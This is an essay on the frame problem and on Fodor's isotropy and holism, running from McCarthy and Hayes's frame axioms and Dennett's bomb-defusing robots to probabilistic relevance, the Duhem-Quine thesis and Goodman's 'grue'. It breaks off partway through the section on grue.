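# Isotropy, holism and whether relevance can be bounded in advance

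## From a problem in logic to a problem about relevance

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set it out in 1969 as the logical problem of how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how anyone with many beliefs manages to think of the ones that matter to the task at hand.

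Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, drew the most far-reaching conclusion from the wider question. Fodor held that any fact a person knows may be relevant to any question, which he called isotropy, and that the support for a claim depends on the whole body of a person's beliefs (holism). If so, nobody can list facts in advance and guarantee that the list contains everything relevant. That would be a problem for psychologists who want to explain thinking as computation, and for engineers who want to prove a system safe by reasoning about a model with a fixed set of variables. Fodor's argument grew out of the logical problem, so the logical problem is discussed first.

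### The technical frame problem

The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* is an object that someone paints and then moves. Two formulas, put into words here, describe the effects of the two actions:

- Once someone has painted an object a given colour, the object has that colour.
- Once someone has moved an object to a given place, the object is in that place.

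Suppose that object A starts out red and in the house. A robot paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the formulas entail only that it is in the garden. They do not entail that A is blue, because nothing in them rules out that moving an object changes its colour. A conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every situation that fits the premises, and these premises also fit a situation in which A turned green on the way to the garden.

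The obvious repair is to write down the missing knowledge:

- An object that someone moves keeps whatever colour it had.
- An object that someone paints stays wherever it was.

McCarthy and Hayes called sentences of this kind frame axioms. They found they needed them while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get into conversation with someone. To complete the proof, they had to add the hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book.

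A realistic description needs a great many such sentences. With M kinds of action and N properties, there are M × N pairs of an action and a property, and each pair in which the action doesn't change the property needs its own frame axiom. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, the total is almost MN. The toy case needs two axioms for its four pairs. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes five properties, the designer writes 500 sentences about what changes and 99,500 about what doesn't.

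The designers would rather write a single rule with exceptions instead, saying that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the designers later remember that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, they have to rewrite the axiom this contradicts rather than just add the new fact.

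Logicians therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. In Raymond Reiter's 1980 version, one default rule replaces all the frame axioms. If a fact holds before an action, the rule lets us conclude that it still holds afterwards, provided that this contradicts nothing else that follows from the theory.

Vladimir Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes how a rival scheme of McCarthy's, which he had applied to moving and painting blocks, later failed on a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The logic allowed an outcome in which the gun unloads itself and Fred survives. People began to doubt Reiter's rule too, although nobody had tested it. Programmers then found efficient ways to run rules of this type, and by 2001 a program was using a version of Reiter's default to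 check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of its control system malfunctioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

Jarek Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, disputes the claim that the technical problem is solved. In one of his cases, Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch and therefore German. One default says that speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch tend to come from Pennsylvania, and another that German speakers tend to come from outside the United States. The common-sense conclusion is that Hermann comes from Pennsylvania, but default logic permits either conclusion and gives no way to choose between them. A programmer can fix this by adding an exception for Pennsylvania Dutch speakers to the rule about German speakers, but then the programmer has worked out which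 fact matters. Such cases seem less like evidence against the claim than evidence of a division of labour, in which logic can now express compactly what stays the same once somebody has decided which facts go into the description and how they bear on one another.

### The robots and the bomb

Philosophers were interested in a question Fodor asked in 1983 about how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate when the robot sets out to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the question with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update the cup's location but can leave the teapot's unchanged. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot has to update the spoon's location too. A robot with a few hundred facts could check them all, but one that knew as much as a person could hardly do that every time it moved.

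Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) made the difficulty famous with a story about three robots. In each case, the robot's spare battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon in a room.

The robot R1 computes that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and it pulls the wagon out in good time. The bomb comes out too and explodes. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but it never inferred that the bomb would therefore come out with the battery.

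The designers decide that their next robot, R1D1, must deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. R1D1 has just deduced that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb goes off. R1D1 could have made the relevant deduction, but it had no way of putting that deduction first.

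So the designers program a third robot, R2D1, to tag implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding one implication after another to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. To tag an implication as irrelevant, the robot must first derive and inspect it, which is the work that ignoring it was meant to save. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's explanation that every axiom added to a deductive system permits more theorems, so axioms about relevance leave all the useless theorems in place and add more about their uselessness. The robot needs to leave most of its knowledge alone without examining it first.

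The designers could not have attached the tags at the factory either, as Gryz shows by varying the story. If the battery is lying on the floor, the bomb on the wagon is irrelevant to fetching it. If the air outside the room is at −100 °C, pulling the wagon out is safe because the cold would freeze the bomb, but none of the robots took temperature into account.

Dennett argues that better knowledge of the world would not be enough to solve the robots' problem. He imagines R1D1 with perfect knowledge of the probabilities of everything it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves, and so on. Only one of these probabilities matters, and the robot still has to find it in time. Even a complete solution to the problem of induction, which asks what one ought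 to believe on given evidence, would not solve this problem. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", Dennett writes, unless its design lets it find the right piece of knowledge at the right moment.

McCarthy was unhappy with how the term had come to be used. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and finding another name for the general one. He also objected that an encyclopedia with no mechanism for using its contents would not walk anywhere. The objection is fair, but it locates the difficulty where Dennett did, in the mechanism for using the contents. Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, argued that Dennett's and Fodor's problems only superficially resemble the AI problem, and that slight variations on familiar AI techniques solve them. Sperber and Wilson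 (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called Fodor's version "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all".

The critics are right about the name, and it is clearer to use two names. The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The relevance problem is how a reasoner with many beliefs finds those that bear on its task, and how it could know that it has found them. Whether the relevance problem is as easy as Lormand thinks depends a good deal on which part of it one means.

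### Four questions under one name

The philosopher Sheldon Chow, writing in 2013, pulled apart several questions that had all gone by the name of the frame problem. Four of them matter here:

- How can a system represent, briefly, the fact that most actions leave most properties unchanged? (This is the technical frame problem.)
- When something happens, which of its beliefs should a system revise?
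- How can a system keep the information it considers small enough to finish in time?
- How can a system know what is relevant, so that the information it considers is mostly the right information?

The subject here is knowing what is relevant, which answers to the other three questions would not settle. Adding another robot to Dennett's story shows why. This robot has a default rule of inertia, so it needs no frame axioms. After each action it revises the beliefs that its rules connect with that action and leaves the rest unchanged, a policy that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It consults at most fifty facts, which a good index supplies within a second, so it will never freeze outside the door. Whether it survives depends on whether the bomb is among those fifty facts, and nothing in its design so far affects whether it is.

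Chow gives a cruder example, a rule to consult only the top three items on one's grocery list. The rule keeps any computation short but doesn't help with anything except, possibly, buying groceries. Search engines show the same gap between speed and relevance on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine given the words "banana" and "mandolin" finds every page that mentions both, among billions, in a fraction of a second. But someone must first realize that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question.

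A perfect answer to the question about revising beliefs would also settle much of the question about relevance, because a system that always revised exactly the right beliefs would have to be sensitive to everything an event affected. Working systems do not come close to this. If nobody has written a rule about spoons in cups, a system using the sleeping dog strategy keeps the belief that the spoon is in the cupboard, and nothing flags the error. McCarthy wrote in 1985 that the planning programs of the day worked, when they did, because their programmers had debugged the collection of facts, and that adding another truth could make a program that had drawn only true conclusions start to draw false ones. Relevance is also an issue when nothing has changed and someone is trying to work out what to believe.

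Knowing what is relevant can mean either being good at finding what matters, as people usually are, or being able to say that nothing that matters is missing. Chow thinks that people seldom have the second kind of knowledge and mostly do not seek it, relying instead on heuristics (procedures that use little information and usually work) and a well-organised memory. But anyone who has to vouch in advance that a list of relevant facts is complete needs that knowledge.

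It is hard to get because most reasoning consists of nondemonstrative inference, in which the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn it. In a deductive proof the premises do guarantee the conclusion, so someone who has a valid proof from true premises need not ask what other facts there are. *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts an everyday example of nondemonstrative inference from the philosopher John Pollock's treatment of perception. The fact that something looks red to me is a reason for me to believe that it is red. If I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the reason loses its force, although the thing looks just as red as before.

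AI researchers rediscovered this pattern in the early 1980s while working on the technical frame problem. Reiter's default rule is an example. It lets one conclude that A is still blue as long as the theory contains nothing to the contrary. How far one should trust that conclusion depends on whether the theory would have included the pot of paint if there had been one. The related qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from having its usual effect.

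Which facts could overturn a conclusion depends on what else one believes. The temperature outside the room bears on whether to pull out the wagon only if the reasoner also believes that extreme cold disables the bomb. Relevance is therefore a relation among at least three things: the fact, the question and the reasoner's background beliefs, which are everything else the reasoner takes for granted when asking whether the fact bears on the question. Because people acquire new background beliefs all the time, a fact that was irrelevant to a question yesterday may be relevant today, even though neither the fact nor the question has changed.

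## Isotropy: any fact may bear on any question

Fodor turned this dependence on background beliefs into a general claim about evidence. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he called the confirmation of scientific hypotheses isotropic, a word physicists use for things that are the same in every direction. He meant that facts supporting or undermining a hypothesis may come from anywhere in what scientists already know. In his example, botany constrains astronomy, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". Applied to reasoners in general, isotropy means that any fact they know may bear on any question, given suitable background beliefs.

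People have since found ways to connect the two subjects. In 2012 the physicist Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a jump in the carbon-14 content of Japanese cedar wood between the growth rings for the years 774 and 775. High-energy particles from space produce carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and trees take it in through photosynthesis. The wood therefore records a burst of particles, which most researchers now attribute to the Sun. A botanist in 1850 could have examined the same wood and learned nothing about the Sun, because the botanist lacked the beliefs about carbon-14 that connect the two subjects and had no way of knowing that such beliefs could be acquired.

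### A connected world with unknown connections

Fodor thinks that confirmation is isotropic because the world is a connected causal system and we don't know how its connections run. If the world consisted of sealed compartments, we could learn nothing about one from what happened in another. If the world were connected but we knew all the connections, we could work out which facts mattered to a question and ignore the rest. Since neither is the case, Fodor argues, we must be ready to change our minds about what is evidence for what as our theories change.

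A fact can be evidence about something it does not affect. The way things fall on Earth became evidence about the planets once Newton had shown that one law governs both. The connection can also run through many steps, as in an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of Fodor's (Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, 2005). How we define art may depend on whether every human culture has it, which may depend on how old art is, which may depend on radiocarbon dates for cave paintings. A correction to the physics of radioactive decay could therefore change our definition of art, although no statement of the physics would mention art.

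Fodor also discusses people who denied isotropy. According to some historians, Galileo's Aristotelian opponents held that only the observed movements of heavenly bodies could count for or against the theory that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. In the traditional Earth-centred arrangement Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so we should never see it almost fully lit. The phases were strong evidence against that arrangement, but they aren't movements, so the rule excluded them. Fodor compares the Aristotelians with linguists who accept only native speakers' intuitions as evidence about grammar and so disregard psychological experiments. He thinks people tend to adopt such rules when a favourite theory is in trouble.

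The case of Venus proves only that one boundary was in the wrong place, and the Aristotelians could have drawn a wider one. But it also illustrates why such boundaries are hard to get right. The Aristotelians took their idea of what could matter to astronomy largely from the astronomy they were defending.

Fodor found the purest form of isotropy in scientific discovery, where people reason by analogy. Physicists used what they knew about flowing water to model electricity, and the solar system to model the atom. Biologists used the market to model natural selection, and psychologists then used natural selection to model how rewards shape behaviour. Each time, someone carried over a structure from a subject that had seemed unrelated to their own. I put less weight on these cases than on Venus, because they are about where ideas come from. The solar system suggested a model of the atom, but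 physicists had to experiment on atoms to find out how good the model was. Fodor thought we understand very little about analogical reasoning, and he did not press the point.

*Contra Isotropy*, a 2002 doctoral dissertation, argues that we should reject the causal premise, the picture of the universe as one connected causal system, because it conflicts with our intuitions about relevance and with methods that scientists use successfully. Experimenters do ignore nearly everything, but a physicist who ignores the traffic outside the laboratory has usually first put the apparatus on a damped table or checked that the vibrations are too weak to matter. These precautions make sense only if the traffic might have mattered. The success of such methods is evidence that many connections are weak, but it doesn't show that anyone could have known this without checking.

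### Modules and central systems

Isotropy matters to psychology because some parts of the mind seem to lack it. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, illustrates this with the blink reflex. Suppose you are certain that someone you have known for years would never poke you in the eye. If they jab a finger at your face fast enough, you will still blink. Your belief about their character is relevant, but the reflex has no access to it.

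Unlike a reflex, perception has to work out what is in front of us from ambiguous signals at the eyes and ears, so it needs background information that the signals don't contain. But it doesn't seem to have access to everything a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor concludes that perception has access to some of a person's background information and is cut off from the rest.

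This restriction is called informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only a limited store of information, even when the wider mind knows more that is relevant. A module is an encapsulated system that makes inferences, and Fodor compares it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The language module, for instance, has a grammar and a vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that Fodor used to characterise modules, including speed, automatic operation and restriction to a particular subject matter. He regarded encapsulation as essential and thought the others tend to accompany it.

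Modules are useful to an animal. A module has little information to search, so it can finish quickly, and it ignores the animal's hopes and expectations, so it will detect a predator even when the animal doesn't want or expect one. But it cannot use information from outside its database to correct its mistakes.

Fodor held that the central systems, which we use for thinking, planning and deciding what to believe, are unencapsulated. A chess player's next move depends on the position, what the player believes about the opponent, and whether the player is trying to win. If a belief about the opponent's health or the time of the last train home turns out to matter, the player can use that too. An encapsulated system could not be isotropic, because facts outside its database cannot affect its conclusions, whatever else the person comes to believe.

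Other psychologists disputed which systems are encapsulated. Sam Glucksberg, in a commentary on Fodor's precis, argued that beliefs also affect perception, for example when people see a fragmentary drawing differently depending on what they believe it represents. If Glucksberg is right, encapsulation is rarer than Fodor thought, but that is no reason to doubt that central systems lack it.

Fodor expected central systems to resist explanation. In his "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", he claimed that the more isotropic a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, notes that much of the research that followed Fodor's book focused on the modules. Whether a process without encapsulation could still be an ordinary computation is a separate question, which depends on what heuristics can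 do.

### How a background belief makes a fact relevant

A modest version of isotropy follows from elementary probability theory, without relying on the history of science or on a view of how causes work in the world.

Let A be a fact that a reasoner might learn, B a statement whose truth is in question, and K the reasoner's background beliefs. A is relevant to B, given K, if learning A would change the probability of B:

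P(B given A and K) ≠ P(B given K)

If the reasoner already knows A, we can compare the probability of B with A included to its probability with A left out.

Take any A and B such that, as far as the reasoner knows, both might be true and both might be false. Suppose the reasoner learns K, the belief that if A then B, in the minimal sense that A does not hold without B. A and K together entail B, so P(B given A and K) is 1. But K alone allows that A and B are both false, so P(B given K) is less than 1. Learning A would therefore raise the probability of B, so A is relevant to B given K.

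The simplest case has four equally likely possibilities. The table shows how their probabilities change as the reasoner learns first K and then A.

| Possibility | At the start | After learning K | After learning K and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A without B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B without A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total probability of B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |

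At the start, A is irrelevant to B. B holds in half of the possibilities in which A holds, so learning A would leave the probability of B at 1/2. Once the reasoner believes K, learning A would raise the probability of B from 2/3 to 1, and learning that A is false would lower it from 2/3 to 1/2.

The derivation assumed that A and B might both be true and might both be false. Most pairs that break this assumption are still relevant to each other. If A and B cannot both be true, learning A refutes B. If they cannot both be false, learning that A is false proves B. The only exceptions are pairs where the reasoner was already certain about A or B. For example, if B was already certain given K, learning A cannot make it more or less certain.

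K states the connection that makes A relevant, but facts that state no such connection can have the same effect. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the question is whether they match. Learning only that the first coin landed heads doesn't help, because the chance of a match is still 1/2. The same is true of learning only that the second coin landed heads. But if you already know how the second coin landed, learning how the first landed tells you whether they match. Anyone who tested the two facts separately and discarded those that made no difference would discard both.

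Chow gives an everyday example in which the connections are looser. You are wondering whether there is any beer in a friend's fridge. Tonight's football result seems irrelevant, so you put the chance of beer at 0.6 whoever won. Then you learn that your friend's favourite team was playing, and that your friend drinks too much whenever it wins. You now put the chance that any beer is left at 0.2 if the team won and 0.8 if it lost. If a win and a loss are equally likely and there are no draws, the chance of beer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 before you hear the result, and hearing it will change that to 0.2 or 0.8.

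Further beliefs can make the match result irrelevant again. If you learn that your friend watched the match in a bar and did all the drinking there, you might put the chance of beer in the fridge at 0.8 whether the team won or lost. If you then learn that your friend brings a crowd home from the bar after a win, you might lower the chance given a win to 0.1, which makes the result more relevant than it ever was. Once you open the fridge, the result is irrelevant again because you know whether there is beer.

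The background beliefs that make a fact relevant don't have to be true. Chow points out that an itch on your left hand can be relevant to whether you will get a promotion, if you hold certain superstitions.

### How much isotropy the argument needs

The superstitious itch suggests that isotropy might be true but unimportant. Whether it is depends on which of these claims one has in mind:

- Any fact could become relevant to any question, given some possible set of background beliefs.
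- Nobody can know, without evidence about the world, that a fact is irrelevant to a question.
- Every fact is relevant to every question now, given the beliefs we actually have.

The derivation proves that any fact could become relevant, leaving aside things the reasoner is already certain of. This alone should not worry anyone. A doctor doesn't have to ask about a patient's star sign just because it would be relevant if astrology were true, since the doctor has plenty of evidence that astrology is false.

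Fodor needs the claim that nobody can know a fact to be irrelevant without evidence, because that is what stops us from drawing a boundary around the relevant facts before we have investigated. The derivation and his point about our ignorance support it together. If some possible belief would connect A with B, then someone who declares A irrelevant to B is relying on there being no true belief of that kind. Whether there is one depends on how the world is arranged. A person who has looked into it may have excellent grounds for leaving A out, but a person who hasn't looked has only a guess. (Tautologies are an exception. We can know without evidence that "it is raining or it isn't" has no bearing on what is in the fridge, but this is no help to anyone who has to decide which real facts to leave out.)

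A defender of probability theory might reply that we can choose our probabilities before we have any evidence. If we choose them so that A and B are independent, then A is irrelevant to B, but only relative to those probabilities. In the football example, you started with a chance of 0.6 whoever won, so the result was irrelevant relative to your probabilities, even though your friend already had the drinking habits you later heard about.

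Even the safest judgments of irrelevance depend on facts that somebody had to discover. Nothing that happens today on a star a hundred light years away can affect an experiment on Earth tomorrow, but we know this because physicists developed and tested the theory of relativity. Chow grants that the position of Jupiter may be relevant to how you should move your hand to pick up a glass of beer. You can safely ignore Jupiter's pull on the glass, which is roughly one thirty-millionth of Earth's, but you know this because astronomers have worked out Jupiter's mass and distance.

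*Holism Without Tears* concludes that if essentially anything could bear on anything else, the boundaries around what one should ideally look at are "at least in principle undrawable". This seems a little too strong, since people draw such boundaries all the time, often for good reasons. Isotropy only rules out drawing them before seeing the evidence and then treating them as beyond revision.

Fodor did not claim that every fact is relevant now, though his wording can suggest it. That claim is false, since the result of one coin toss is irrelevant to the result of a second, independent toss. In his commentary *Fodor's holism*, the philosopher Clark Glymour complains that he cannot tell what Fodor means by "can" and "possible". If Fodor meant that we consult all our beliefs before we accept a conclusion, or that we consider every possible domain when we look for evidence, he was plainly wrong.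 Glymour says that astrophysicists never cite botanical facts "except out of whimsy", and challenges Fodor to find a twentieth-century paper in which anyone sane worries whether astrophysics and botany are consistent.

The astronomer A. E. Douglass comes close to meeting the challenge, since he spent decades of that century measuring tree rings to look for the sunspot cycle. Still, Glymour is right about what scientists usually do. Fodor concedes that most of the time we can't think of a connection when he writes "if only we could think of ways to make them connect".

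### Is everyday thought like science?

Fodor reached his conclusion about minds by comparing everyday thought with science. He describes scientific discovery as higher cognition "writ large". Science and everyday thought both use nondemonstrative inference about a world whose workings we don't know, so if scientists have good reason to let evidence come from anywhere, so does everyone else. Science is also easier to study than private thought, because scientists publish their reasoning.

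Pinker objects that scientific and everyday inference work in very different ways. Thousands of scientists may contribute to one scientific inference over centuries, with the help of mathematics, instruments, journals and critics, and the histories then leave out the false starts. One person makes an everyday inference in a few seconds, and psychologists study the errors. Pinker sees no reason to assume that a typical person, alone and unprompted, would work out that a metal need not be solid.

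Fodor considered this objection in 2000 and replied that it was "wildly implausible" that the structure of human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, since the objection contrasts a single mind with the whole of Western science, not with earlier minds. I think Pinker is right about the reply, but the thought behind it has some merit. Institutions can store, check and spread ideas, but the idea that tree rings might record the Sun had to occur to somebody, presumably someone with a brain much like ours. So a single mind can connect remote subjects, though it may not do so often, quickly or reliably.

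The philosophers Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels make a different criticism in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition* (2014). They argue that people misunderstand how science relates to everyday thought because they fail to distinguish between different types of theories of scientific inference, and they accuse Fodor of confounding several claims about the holism of scientific inference. Such a confusion could matter here because a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis might be true even if no scientist reasoned in accordance with it, just as the rules of arithmetic hold for people who can't add. The fact that anything we know may bear on a hypothesis doesn't show that a research community has some procedure for considering all of it, still less that a person deciding whether to take an umbrella has one.

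*Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016), a rejoinder in *Philosophical Psychology*, defends the usefulness of the analogy, arguing that Fuller and Samuels overlooked some subtleties in Fodor's arguments. It takes a more cautious position than Fodor's, holding that everyday thought is like scientific inference, but not precisely in the way he claimed.

For isotropy, that seems roughly right to me. In the football example, one person connects two unrelated topics in a moment, without journals or instruments, and could do the same with almost any other pair of topics after learning the right thing about them. That is enough to make everyday thought isotropic, because it means any belief may bear on a question. Everyday thought is less thorough than science, though. Scientists may spend years looking for a connection that nobody has noticed, while someone who wants a beer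 will just look in the fridge.

Glymour thinks people rarely use this freedom because they start out with general strategies for forming beliefs and learn to apply them separately in each subject, until most subjects are isolated from most others. But he adds that this learned encapsulation is defeasible. If astrophysics and the theory of evolution contradict each other, we can notice and revise one of them. Something close to this happened in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have been shining for nearly as long as Darwin's theory seemed to require. Kelvin did not know about nuclear fusion, which keeps the Sun shining for billions of years. We can therefore use one science to correct another when we have reason to, whereas the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal however often we measure them. Glymour presents his account as an alternative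 to Fodor's, but it is consistent with isotropy.

This dispute about how minds work has little bearing on whether an inference is sound. The argument from evidence and ignorance applies to a person, a research community or a machine. Even if people turned out to ignore nearly everything they know and get on perfectly well, they wouldn't have grounds for saying that what they ignored on a particular occasion was irrelevant.

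Pinker doubts that people have a special gift for finding everything relevant to a question. His example is the dot-com bubble, when people chose investments by listening to their brothers-in-law and to confident strangers on the telephone. If people did have such a gift, the dispute would matter more, because we could ask an experienced person whether a list had left anything out. An expert would presumably do better than those investors. But when an expert can't think of anything missing, that is only evidence that the list is complete, and its strength depends on the expert's record of noticing omissions.

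## Holism: support that depends on the whole body of belief

Isotropy is about which facts may bear on a question. Fodor paired it with the claim that, once those facts are known, how much support an answer has depends on features of the whole belief system, such as how simple the system is with the answer included. He called this property "Quinean", after the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose own holism began with a point about failed predictions.

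### The planet that strayed

By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from the path astronomers had calculated for it. The calculation relied on Newton's law of gravitation, a list of the bodies heavy enough to pull on Uranus, decades of older observations and a great deal of arithmetic. At least one of these had to be wrong, but logic alone did not settle which. Some astronomers wondered whether the law of gravitation held exactly so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle looked for it from Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

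Le Verrier later tried the same solution on Mercury, whose orbit rotates around the Sun about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's law implies. He proposed unseen matter close to the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they had already named Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the law instead, so that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's law. The two failures had looked much alike, although the first was due to a missing planet and the second to an error in the law.

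The Duhem-Quine thesis, named after Quine and the French physicist Pierre Duhem, generalises from such cases. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

People still have to choose what to give up. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, describes Quine's view that they revise only as much as they must, a policy Quine called the "maxim of minimum mutilation". Adding a planet meant adding one item to a list, whereas a new law of gravitation would have upset calculations about every other planet, the Moon and the tides. Quine thought that logic and mathematics seem immune to revision for the same reason, because giving up one of their laws would "reverberate intolerably".

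Carlson asks why it should, since people can reject a general law and keep most of its instances. Someone who discovers that not all swans are white can still believe that the swans in the local park are white. Carlson answers that we also use general laws to reach other conclusions, which lose their support if we give up the laws. How disruptive it is to revise a belief therefore depends on what else people have used it to infer, and nobody could find that out by examining the belief on its own.

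### Modest and radical versions

Different claims go by the name of holism, and Morrison, in *Evidential Holism*, separates a number of them, including these:

- Statements imply observations only in combination with other statements.
- Experiments confirm or refute bodies of statements, never single statements.
- When a prediction fails, any of the statements behind it could be to blame.
- Experience could lead us to revise any belief whatever.

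Statements imply observations only in combination, which is close to a truism. The claim that experience could lead us to revise any belief is much more radical, since it applies even to the belief that 5 + 7 = 12. This claim does not follow from the fact that any assumption might be to blame for a failed prediction, though Quine seems to have inferred it from that. An assumption might be at fault even though no replacement for it would make the theory's predictions correct. Adolf Grünbaum made this criticism of Duhem in 1960, and later commentators replied that the criticism holds against Quine but not Duhem.

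The claims also vary in scope. Quine wrote that "the whole of science" is involved in making a prediction, but later retreated to "more modest chunks". Duhem had spoken only of the group of theories that a physicist accepts as beyond dispute. The modest version fits the case of Uranus better, because Le Verrier's calculation had a finite number of steps and premises, and none of the premises came from unrelated sciences such as botany.

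A further question is whether single statements have any support of their own. If only whole theories had support, nobody could say the behaviour of Uranus counted more against the list of planets than against the law of gravitation. Morrison notes that Quine did not go this far and was happy for scientists to use probability theory to assess single statements.

To use invented numbers, suppose astronomers are 99% sure of the law and 60% sure that there is no unseen body near enough and heavy enough to matter, and treat the two questions as independent. Suppose also that the planet's observed path rules out the combination of the law and no unseen body, and is equally likely under the other three combinations. Then their confidence in the law falls only to about 98%, while their confidence that there is no unseen body falls to about 1%. If they had already searched thoroughly and were 99.9%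 sure that no such body exists, the same observation would reduce their confidence in the law to about 9%.

| Situation | Belief | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched | The law holds | 99% | 97.5% |
| Nobody has searched | There is no unseen body | 60% | 1.5% |
| A thorough search found nothing | The law holds | 99% | 9% |
| A thorough search found nothing | There is no unseen body | 99.9% | 90.9% |

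The blame depends on what else the astronomers believe, so this is a form of holism. This form is very manageable because it involves only two beliefs and the astronomers know which two.

### Simplicity and the whole belief system

Fodor's version is harder to manage. He agreed that single hypotheses have degrees of support, but thought the degree depends on the entire belief system. In *The Modularity of Mind* he imagined two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions about algae and everything else anyone can think to test. One may still have more support, because it is simpler or because accepting it would change less of what scientists already believe.

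Physics has a well-known pair of roughly this kind in Hendrik Lorentz's mature theory of the electron and Einstein's special theory of relativity, which predict the same results for experiments on moving bodies and light. Lorentz's theory includes an ether, a medium at absolute rest that no experiment can detect, and physicists prefer Einstein's theory, which has no ether.

Serious pairs of rival theories that fit all the same observations may be rare. One can easily construct a silly pair by swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, which changes what the theory says about each without changing any observation it implies. Quine regarded this as trivial because one can translate the result back. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought it an open question whether our whole theory of the world has such a rival that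 resists translation. Fodor doesn't need one, though, because scientists often have to choose between hypotheses before anyone has devised a test to separate them, and simplicity matters then too.

A reasoner could be isotropic without being holistic in this sense. A judge might admit evidence on any subject, then add up the weight of each item for and against the accused without considering whether the resulting story is coherent. Conversely, a visual system could be holistic about its own small store of information without being isotropic. If it settles on the simplest scene that would account for the whole image on the retina, then whether it detects an edge in one corner depends on everything else in the image. But it is encapsulated, so it can't draw on information outside that store.

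Holism makes relevance harder to determine in a mind that can draw on all its beliefs. A belief that is not evidence for or against a hypothesis may still affect how neatly the hypothesis fits with the other beliefs. Someone who examined each belief separately could miss this effect.

Fodor objects that if, for convenience, we judge simplicity over an arbitrary small selection of beliefs instead of the whole body, we can rig the selection to favour any hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that the Earth is flat does very well if it is judged only by what a person sees while walking around Kansas. Once we add lunar eclipses, ships that disappear hull first, and the fact that the Sun is up in Kansas when it is dark in Perth, the hypothesis needs a separate ad hoc explanation for each.

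We can make any hypothesis that doesn't contradict itself look good by choosing which beliefs to judge it against. It will seem to disturb nothing if we leave out every belief that conflicts with it, and it will look simple if we keep only the facts that it explains without extra assumptions.

Scientists don't usually choose their evidence this way. They judge simplicity within a field whose boundaries they inherited, which limits the opportunities for cheating. But an honest selection can also mislead. As long as astronomers considered only Mercury, Hall's new exponent was about the simplest possible repair, since it changed a single number. In 1903 Ernest Brown compared it with the motion of the Moon, which ruled out so large a change. Anyone who trusts a judgment made within a field is assuming that beliefs from outside the field would not reverse it.

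### Grue and fridgeons

How simple a theory looks also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2100 or later will be blue.

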